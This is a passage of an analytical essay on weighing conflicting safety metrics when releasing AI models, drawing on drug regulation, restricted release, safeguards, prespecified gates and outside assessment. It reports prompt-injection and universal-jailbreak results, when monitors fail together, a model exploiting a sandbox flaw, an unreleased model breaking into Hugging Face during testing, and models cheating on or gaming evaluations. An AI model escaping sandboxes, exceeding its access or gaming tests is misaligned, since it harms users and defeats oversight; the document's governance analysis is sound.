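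That is a good argument for giving an independent body the power to approve AI models, but such a body would find it just as hard to weigh unlike harms. Its staff could demand better evidence and would have no sales to protect. They would still have to decide how much worse a model may become at discussing self-harm if it resists more prompt injections, and unlike the FDA, they would have few measured outcomes to guide them. They might also be too cautious, because the public can more easily identify people harmed by a model the body approved than people harmed by an older model that stayed in use.

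## Restricted release, added safeguards and repair

Drug regulators can do more than approve a drug or refuse it. The FDA approved prasugrel but told doctors not to give it to stroke patients. AI developers also have more choices than releasing the candidate to everyone or holding it back:

- *Restricted release*: offer the candidate only to some users or for some uses. In a *staged release*, the developer starts with a small group and widens access over time.
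- *Partial replacement*: keep the incumbent for the people or conversations that the candidate handles worse.
- *Added safeguards*: put a filter or a monitor around the candidate.
- *Repair*: retrain the candidate and test it again.
- *Dated commitment*: release the candidate now and promise to fix the problem by a stated date.

Suppose the developer in the invented example sends conversations about self-harm to the incumbent and everything else to the candidate. If its classifier recognises 90% of those conversations, the violation rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 0.8%, or 0.53%. Suppose the developer also adds a program that compares the agent's reports with a log of its actions and catches half of the false reports.

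| Metric | Incumbent | Candidate | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related jailbreaks that succeed | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompt injections that succeed | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| False reports that reach the user | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Self-harm policy violations | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.53% |

On its own, the candidate failed a non-regression gate with 0.2-point margins, but the combined system would pass if these are the true rates.

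The developer couldn't have fixed the false reports by bringing back the incumbent, because the agents that report on their work also read emails that may contain prompt injections. Giving those agents' tasks to the incumbent would have raised successful injections from 1.5% to 4.0%.

### A drug that came back with restrictions

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis (MS). The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one-year data and required the manufacturer to obtain two-year data. The drug cut relapses by about 68% compared with a placebo, according to *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, a presentation by a senior FDA official (Temple, 2014).

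In February 2005, the FDA learned that two patients had developed PML, a brain infection later linked to efalizumab. Both had taken natalizumab with another MS drug for more than two years. Its makers withdrew natalizumab on February 28, and researchers then found a third case in a Crohn's disease trial, as Pharmacy Times (2007) reports. About 7,000 people had received at least one dose, but far fewer had taken it for over two years.

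A review of the trial patients found no further cases, which put the known risk at about three in 3,000. Nobody knew whether longer treatment would raise the risk. At a meeting of the FDA's advisers in March 2006, patients who understood that PML could kill them strongly favoured bringing the drug back, and the advisers unanimously agreed.

The FDA approved its return that June, with restrictions set out in the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*:

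- Patients had to have relapsing MS, take natalizumab without other immune-modifying drugs, and generally have had no success with other treatments or be unable to tolerate them.
- Only registered doctors, infusion centres and pharmacies could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it.
- Doctors had to obtain a brain scan before treatment, to help them distinguish later MS symptoms from PML.
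- They had to examine each patient after three months, after six months and every six months from then on, and report to the manufacturer.

The manufacturer also had to follow 5,000 patients for five years. Katz, from the FDA's neurology division, explains in slides that the programme was meant to make sure patients and doctors understood the drug's benefits and risks.

The restrictions didn't eliminate PML. Two new cases appeared in 2008, both in patients taking natalizumab alone, so avoiding other immune drugs didn't always prevent it. By September 2013 there had been 401 cases worldwide. But doctors could now identify the patients at most risk. Among people with antibodies to the virus that causes PML, the risk was below one in 1,000 in the first two years of treatment for those who had never taken immunosuppressants, and 13 in 1,000 in the third and fourth years for those who had.

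Temple thought the drug's return was plainly needed in 2006 because patients had few alternatives. By 2014 several new MS pills were available, so fewer patients needed to take the risk. An AI developer should similarly review a restricted release when a safer model becomes available, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Natalizumab also shows that a staged release can miss rare or delayed harms. A developer has to follow about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 1,000, and has to follow them long enough for the harm to emerge. One-year trials could not have revealed an infection that appeared after 28 and 36 months.

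### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a question, most Claude applications pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

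Someone defending a hospital's network and someone attacking it may ask the same question. If a model is given only the question, it has to help both or refuse both. Anthropic can help the defender and refuse the attacker by checking who is asking. These checks improve its ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which changing the refusal threshold alone would not do.

Anthropic first limited its Mythos-class model to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. The US government then imposed export controls because of a jailbreak technique. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's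 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

The safeguards also affect harmless work. On a benchmark of tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic as attributing the gap to tasks that triggered its cybersecurity safeguards, although none of the tasks was about hacking. Fable users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

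Restricting access helps most against misuse, where the danger depends on who the user is, and much less against a model that misbehaves on its own. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Vetting the partner could not have prevented the incident, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Similarly, if a candidate model makes more false reports than its predecessor, trusted customers will receive them too.

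### When the older model is the weak point

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as customers would use it, with safeguards that send some requests to older models. In one test, an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios hid instructions in coding tasks, and 57% of its attempts succeeded. All the successful attacks were among the roughly 64% of requests that the safeguards had sent to Opus 4.8, and none were among the 2,826 cases that Fable answered itself.

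Fable might still have failed on the requests that the safeguards picked out, since those look like hacking and may contain the most effective attacks. Anthropic would have to give both models the same requests to find out. In a separate benchmark of prompt injections, attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.07% against Fable.

Switching to Opus 4.8 makes sense for the risk Anthropic had in mind, because an older model is less skilled at hacking and so less useful to a criminal. But weaker hacking skill doesn't protect a user whose agent obeys a hidden instruction to leak private files. Anthropic can reduce this risk with another safeguard, which inspects what the agent reads before the agent acts on it. This safeguard cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 13%.

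The combined system in the invented example has a similar flaw. Someone who wants help with a weapon could mention suicide and be transferred to the incumbent, which is twice as easy to jailbreak. The 1.0% in the table is therefore too optimistic if the attacker knows about the transfer. The developer could add a weapons filter to the incumbent, but would then have to maintain and test two models. Keeping an old model also means paying for computers to run it and staff to protect it against new attacks.

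### Finding the right users

A developer that keeps the existing model for teenagers has to know which users are teenagers. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 depend on the same knowledge. On a test of difficult requests for gore, 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the policy, compared with 20% of GPT-5.5's. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT adds protections for users the company believes may be under 18. Those protections may help, but only when OpenAI recognises that a user may be a teenager.

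Suppose OpenAI had kept the old Luna model for teenagers, with an age check that missed one in ten of them. On the test where GPT-6 Luna did badly, the average failure rate for teenagers would have been 9.2% instead of 26.6%, assuming that the missed teenagers were typical. But teenagers who lie about their age to avoid restrictions could be the ones who most need protection.

An age check also flags some adults. If 5% of users are teenagers and the check wrongly flags 5% of adults, about half of the people it flags will be adults, even if it catches every teenager. That may be acceptable if those adults get a slightly older model, but less so if they lose a service they rely on.

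Identity checks can fail in the same way. OpenAI gives approved security researchers more freedom to use its models for cybersecurity, but a thief who takes over such an account gets the same freedom. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on extra account security to keep access to its most capable models for this work.

### When a safeguard can make up for a weaker model

The cybersecurity safeguards OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but they also block more harmless requests. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This is a sensible compromise if that model is safe enough, because an attacker who retries gets no more help than it already offered.

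A safeguard can offset a regression only if it is better than the protection around the incumbent. If a model answers a share *p* of harmful requests and the safeguard misses a share *q* of those answers, then

system failure rate = *p* × *q*.

On OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, the share of unsafe replies rose from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusals of harmless biology questions fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. In a separate test, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases. If we apply that figure to both models, the share of severe requests that produce an unsafe reply the monitor misses rises from 0.22% to 0.30%. Both rates are low, but the relative increase is the same as without the monitor. To cancel it, the new model's monitor would have to miss only 3.8% of unsafe replies instead of 5.2%.

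GPT-5.6 may have achieved this. OpenAI found that its reasoning monitor, which makes the final judgement, performed about as well as GPT-5.5's. OpenAI also added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, but it doesn't give an equivalent result for the whole GPT-5.5 system, so readers can't tell whether the classifiers made up the difference.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the model does. If both failed on the same requests, as many as 5.2% could get through instead of 0.30%. OpenAI tries to prevent this by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers.

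A monitor that misses many steps can still stop a long attack. OpenAI's system caught 80.6% of dangerous cybersecurity cases on its test, and OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of steps. If each step had an independent 19.4% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker would get ten steps in a row past it less than once in ten million tries. But the chances aren't independent if the attacker finds a *universal jailbreak*, which works on many requests without changes.

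OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for such jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks when blocking was turned off, and 10.0% with the initial safeguards on. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the model solved none. The repair worked, but this result covers only one attack. The UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. However, its testers had information about the safeguards that real attackers would lack.

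Filters also work better for some regressions than others. A filter can block a dangerous answer about a virus before the user sees it. But emotional dependence may develop over hundreds of replies that each look harmless, so a filter that checks one reply at a time could miss it.

A safeguard has to reach everyone the regression affects. With Fable 5, Anthropic found regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing the model's instructions on claude.ai, its own chat service. Companies that build their own chatbots on the model don't get those instructions automatically, so their users would still face the regressions unless the companies added similar protection.

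### How to test the whole system

A developer that relies on a safeguard has to test the model with and without it. OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content without the outer safeguards to check that the model itself is safe enough, which also shows how much would go wrong if the safeguards failed. Anthropic tested Fable with the switch to Opus 4.8 turned on, which showed how the parts work together and revealed a weakness that testing Fable alone would have missed.

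A fair non-regression gate compares the old and new systems, each with the safeguards users would get. Testing only the new model with a filter would count the filter's effect as an improvement in the model, even though the developer could have added the same filter to the old one.

The testers should also be allowed to attack the transfer between models, for example by disguising a weapons request as a conversation about self-harm. The developer should record which model gave each answer, as Anthropic did, and count how many harmless requests the system blocks or sends to a weaker model. It also has to retest the whole system after adding a filter, because the filter can change which requests reach the older model even if both models stay the same.

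### Mixing the old model with the new

Repairing the candidate avoids most of these complications and sometimes takes only weeks, as it did between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2. If the repair fails, the developer needs a model to return to. Zhang and colleagues' procedure uses the exact stored incumbent rather than a retrained copy, which might behave differently and would need its own tests.

Zhang and colleagues also consider models between the incumbent and the candidate. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights (not to be confused with the weights in a weighted score). If θ₀ stands for the incumbent's weights and θ₁ for the candidate's, a developer can create a blend:

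θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁.

Setting λ to 0 gives the incumbent, and setting it to 1 gives the candidate. The developer can also divide the network into blocks and choose a different λ for each.

The example has two blocks and eight metrics, and higher is better on every metric. The first metric changes by −0.08λ₁ + 0.02λ₂, and each of the other seven changes by 0.10λ₁ + 0.04λ₂. No metric may fall by more than 0.01.

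| Choice | λ₁ | λ₂ | Change in first metric | Average gain | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full update | 1 | 1 | −0.06 | 0.115 | No |
| Best single setting | 1/6 | 1/6 | −0.01 | 0.019 | Yes |
| Best separate settings | 0.375 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.067 | Yes |

Only the first block's update harms the first metric. If both blocks share one setting, the developer also has to give up five-sixths of the second block's update, even though that update improves every metric. Separate settings let the developer keep all of it, which raises the first metric a little and leaves room for more of the first block's update.

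Zhang and colleagues constructed these formulas to produce the advantage, and warn that the formulas are not evidence that real networks keep fragile abilities in particular layers. In their two experiments with real networks, separate settings for each layer did slightly worse than a single setting. In the first, further training on only half of the digits cut a small digit-recognition network's accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%, and blending restored it to about 95%. In the second, further training on all the digits raised accuracy, and the full update did slightly better than either kind of blend.

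Blending also requires two models whose weights correspond, such as a model and a further-trained version of it. It won't work between models of different sizes. The blended model may behave unlike either original, so the developer has to test it like any other candidate.

### Release now, fix later

If a developer releases the candidate and commits to fixing the regression by a set date, users face the regression until the fix arrives. At a million self-harm conversations a year, the candidate's 0.3-point regression means about 490 extra policy violations in 60 days and 3,000 in a year.

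The FDA's original approval of natalizumab was a commitment of this kind, since the manufacturer had to supply two-year data later. Doctors found the PML cases in the drug's continuing trials. Patients still took an unknown risk in the meantime, but researchers were monitoring them and the companies could stop sales.

An AI developer that sets a deadline and a test for the fix should also say what will happen if the model doesn't pass in time. By default, it should return the affected users to the previous model, which means keeping that model ready to run. Without a set consequence, the developer has little reason to hurry once customers rely on the new model and the developer's staff have started on the next one.

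The next model may arrive before the fix. If the developer compares it with the current self-harm rate of 0.8%, a model that merely matches that rate will pass the gate, and the regression will become permanent. The developer should compare it with the original 0.5% until it has delivered the promised fix.

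## Who sets the margins and weights, and when

A developer that promises to fix a regression can avoid fixing it by raising the baseline from 0.5% to 0.8%, or by changing the margins, limits or weights. A rule restrains a developer only if the developer sets these numbers before seeing the results.

### Fixing the numbers before the results

*Prespecification* means writing down a rule, with all its numbers, before seeing the results. Without it, someone who knows the results of the invented example can justify either decision under any of the rules.

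| Choice | Setting that releases the candidate | Setting that holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in a non-regression gate | 0.7 points on every metric | 0.2 points on every metric |
| Baseline for a gate with 0.2-point margins | An older model that did worse than the candidate on all four metrics | The incumbent |
| Absolute limit on self-harm violations | 1% | 0.6% |
| Metric ranked first | Weapons-related jailbreaks | Self-harm violations |
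| Weights on jailbreaks, injections, false reports and self-harm | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3, 10 |

None of these settings is absurd, so a reader who sees only the one the developer chose has no reason to suspect anything.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results also removes the protection of a non-inferiority test. The test passes an unacceptable candidate at most 5% of the time, but only if the margin doesn't depend on the data. With 1,000 prompts per model, the self-harm results were compatible with a worsening of up to 0.89 points. A developer that sees this figure can pass the candidate by setting the margin at 0.9, and could pass any other candidate the same way.

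Besides the margins, the developer should decide in advance how it will treat doubtful grades, how many prompts it will use and which version is the baseline. Suppose it uses a simple gate on the observed rates, and the candidate has eight self-harm violations in 1,000 prompts against the incumbent's five. If staff recheck only the candidate's eight and dismiss two as grader errors, the worsening falls from 0.3 to 0.1 percentage points and the candidate passes.

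Developers can't be completely blind to the results, because they test a model throughout its training. But they can set the margins and weights before running the final test on fresh prompts. If publishing the rule would help attackers, a developer can give a sealed copy to an outside assessor. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the rule, a short code computed from its text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

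Timing isn't enough, though. A developer could set a margin of 20 points a year in advance and still release almost anything.

### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer gets the revenue from a release, while other people suffer much of the harm. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to the developer and causes $150 million of harm, of which the developer bears $30 million through lawsuits and lost customers. The developer gains $70 million, but the release does $50 million more harm than good. This incentive may cause even sincere staff to drift towards loose margins, because setting margins involves many small judgements.

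Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The EU Code encourages companies to separate roles further by having an executive who isn't responsible for research or products monitor risk management. This separation helps, although the executive still works for the company.

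Developers don't always judge themselves leniently. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra even though releasing it would presumably have made money. Developers also know more about their models than anyone else, but outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why a second opinion is useful.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a small survey about use of the model and counted one missing answer as a "no".

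The next dispute was about a result close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Publicly, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not doubled its pace. Privately, its central estimate of the speed-up factor was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

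METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it obscured how close the call was, which is what a reader most needs to know about a threshold.

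### What happens to a metric once it becomes a gate

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A test that tracks a harm well may track it much less well once a launch depends on the score and people start trying to improve that score.

Some of this happens even when no one tries to cheat. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model. Their true rates of false reports vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the developer's test adds random error of the same size. On average, the version with the best score will look about 0.65 points better than the mean of all versions, but it will really be only about 0.33 points better.

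Training towards a measure can do more damage, as it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings in 2025. Models can also exploit tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that when METR evaluated GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. In 2026, peralice's tests of Claude Fable 5.2 suggested that it was much better than Opus 5.5 at avoiding recognisable traps but lied roughly as often. A developer that used those traps as its release gate would have recorded a large gain in honesty.

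A gate is meant to push developers to improve the behaviour it measures, and that pressure is useful as long as they have no easier way to raise the score. Developers can keep the gate's prompts out of training and replace them regularly. They can also run a second test of the same behaviour that doesn't affect the launch. If false reports halve on the gated test but don't change on the other, the model has probably learned the gated test. An outside assessor is well placed to run the second test. Under the EU Code, developers agree not to train on independent evaluators' test runs without permission.

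### What outside assessors can see and stop

Outside assessors gained much more access in autumn 2026. When METR assessed GPT-5 a year earlier, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that to be independent they can't own shares in the company. Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them.

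OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November. It names four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, out of a legitimate concern about helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers know that the conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they can't check whether that evidence supports them.

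OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides its safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These reviews would be a natural time to set a release rule, before the model reaches the final tests.

OpenAI is also working towards *safety cases*, structured arguments about risk backed by evidence. In September, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case could show how a developer combined conflicting results, but only if it includes the weights or limits the developer used.

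Neither company has given its assessors the power to block a release. Assessors can still influence a release, as SecureBio did when its findings led OpenAI to repair GPT-6.2 Astra. Governments have stronger powers. The US government used export controls against Fable 5, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model's access to the market.

Assessors may not see how a developer weighed conflicting results if their scope doesn't cover it. In 2025, Anthropic showed METR (2025) the internal evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 hadn't passed a threshold for autonomy, but that decision concerned only one risk. METR's October assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, and OpenAI's assessors are examining alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of these topics covers how OpenAI weighed Luna's improvements against emotional dependence among teenagers.

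### Measure 7.2 of the EU Code

The EU Code comes closer to requiring such an explanation. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code prepares a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report must include:

- a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
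- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a description of how the developer decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The second item is the most useful because it amounts to a test, set in advance, for reconsidering the release. Suppose a developer argues that weapons risk is acceptable because a filter catches 95% of successful jailbreaks. The developer might state that this argument no longer holds if the filter catches less than 90% in a monthly test, or if someone publishes a jailbreak that reliably gets past it. If either happens, the developer has to update the report and reassess the risk.

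The AI Office gets the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires, while the public gets a summary at most. The report must contain all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but must still provide the Measure 7.2 reasons without delay.

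The Code also suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which gives outside evaluators some protection against being rushed. SecureBio received its first version of GPT-6.2 Astra 16 working days before the public release, and the repaired versions only about six working days before it. Six days was enough to repeat a test of refusals, but it would be short for a full evaluation.

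Measure 7.2 doesn't settle how to combine conflicting results, because a developer could satisfy it without stating any weights. It also applies only to systemic risks, and it's unclear whether a regression on self-harm would count as one. The Code lists public mental health among the examples developers should consider, but a systemic risk also has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

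### Whose weights should count?

An independent body would still have to choose weights, and reasonable people disagree about them. Here are invented weights for three groups, in the order jailbreaks, injections, false reports and self-harm. A negative total favours replacing the incumbent. The last column is for the combined system from the previous section, which sends self-harm conversations to the incumbent and checks the agent's reports.

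| Group | Weights | Candidate alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use agents at work | 2, 3, 4, 2 | −6.5 | −10.2 |
| Suicide prevention clinicians | 1, 1, 1, 20 | +3.1 | −3.1 |
| Biosecurity experts | 20, 1, 1, 3 | −21.0 | −22.6 |

The clinicians would reject the candidate, and the other groups would accept it. Adding the three totals gives −24.4, which favours release. But if the clinicians multiplied all their weights by ten, the sum would become +3.5, which favours rejection, even though their preferences hadn't changed. Making each group's weights add to 100 would prevent this, but would assume that every group has an equal stake in the decision.

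Some of the disagreement is about facts. Biosecurity experts can estimate how much a jailbreak would help an attacker, and clinicians can estimate how dangerous a bad reply is. But neither group has special authority to decide how many hours of lost work are as bad as an injury. People who have been through a suicidal crisis may know about harms that the experts miss. Surveying users isn't enough, because the victims of an attack may never have used the model.

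The EU Code mentions surveys and community consultations, including research on vulnerable groups, as ways to gather information about risk. It also asks developers to state whether outside input affects their decisions, but it doesn't give any group a vote.

A developer should first look for an option that every group accepts, such as the combined system in the table. If there isn't one, it should publish the result under each group's weights instead of averaging them, so that the people who lose can see that the developer overruled them. When the harm falls mainly on people who aren't the developer's customers, a public authority has a better claim than the developer to set the weights.

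### What Arrow's theorem implies

A developer comparing three models might try to avoid weights by using only the models' rankings on each metric and choosing the model that more metrics rank as safer.

| Metric | Safest | Second | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | P | Q | R |
| False reports | Q | R | P |
| Self-harm violations | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on two of the three metrics, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. Choosing whichever wins on most metrics would therefore mean replacing R with Q, Q with P, and then P with R again.

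In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this problem is general. If there are at least three options and a finite number of separate rankings, no method can always produce a complete overall ranking without cycles and also meet these four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every metric ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
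- The overall order of two models depends only on how each metric orders those two.
- No single metric always decides the order whenever it favours one model over another.

Lexicographic priority fails the last condition because the top-ranked metric decides whenever the models differ on it. Dominance avoids that but leaves many pairs of models unranked. Giving models points for first, second and third place produces a complete ranking, but adding or removing a third model can reverse the order of the other two.

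The theorem doesn't apply to a single choice between two models, where counting the metrics that favor each model can meet all the conditions. But a developer that makes a series of these choices is comparing three or more models over time and can end up in the cycle above.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the method uses only rankings, not how much better one model is than another. Expected harm in a common unit provides that information, so a weighted score based on it can avoid the problem. Measuring each metric more precisely isn't enough without a way to compare their units. The theorem therefore explains why it is hard to decide without weights, but it doesn't show that every set of weights is equally good or that release decisions are arbitrary.

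The same reasoning applies to groups of people. If users, clinicians and security experts submit only their rankings of three or more models, no method of combining the rankings can meet all four conditions.

### When the rule didn't foresee the problem

A serious objection to prespecification is that nobody can set a margin for a failure they haven't imagined. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so a strict rule based on its existing metrics would have approved the model.

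Old rules can also stop fitting new models. Most of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 dated from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI hadn't been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. It then made the monitoring, which requires roughly 20% more computing power, mandatory for its most capable training runs.

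OpenAI was right to add the monitoring after the incident instead of waiting for a scheduled review. But a developer could use the same freedom to loosen a threshold that its next model is about to cross. Outsiders need to be able to tell these cases apart.

The best way to meet the objection is to allow departures from the rule, provided the developer records and explains them. The record should give the result under the original rule, the new evidence, the person who approved the departure and the date the departure expires. If the developer changes the rule permanently, it should report the current candidate's result under both versions. The EU Code already requires a changelog when a developer updates its framework or a Model Report.

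Departing from the rule to hold a model back needs less justification than departing from it to release one, because the developer usually loses money by holding. If departures were equally likely to go either way, nine or more out of ten departures would favour release only about 1% of the time, so a developer with that record would have to explain why its rule so often turned out to be too strict.

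### What a developer would have to disclose

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compares eight release documents from four companies. The stronger ones let an outside reader follow the argument from a measured capability, through a threshold and its safeguards, to the remaining risk and the decision. For conflicting metrics, a reader would also need to see how the developer combined the results. These items would make the decision checkable:

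| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the candidate, incumbent and safeguards | Whether the developer tested what users will get |
| The decision rule, its numbers and the date it fixed them | Whether it chose the rule before seeing the results |
| Reasons for the numbers, and who disagreed | Whether the margins and weights reflect the likely harm |
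| Prompts, number of attempts and grader errors for both models | Whether the comparison is fair |
| Every result, with margins of error and results for the main user groups | Whether an average hides a serious regression |
| Number of versions tested, including those that failed | Whether the candidate may have passed by luck |
| The rule's verdict and any departure from it | Whether the developer followed its own rule |
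| Alternatives it considered, such as keeping the incumbent for some users | Whether it could have avoided the regression |
| Conditions that would reverse the decision | Whether later evidence should lead to a withdrawal |

A developer can't publish everything on this list. Its weapons prompts could help attackers, and a test is no longer reliable once its questions are public. The developer can show this material to an outside assessor and let the assessor judge the redactions, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. The decision rule should rarely need redacting, because knowing that the limit on self-harm violations is 0.2 points, for example, wouldn't help an attacker.
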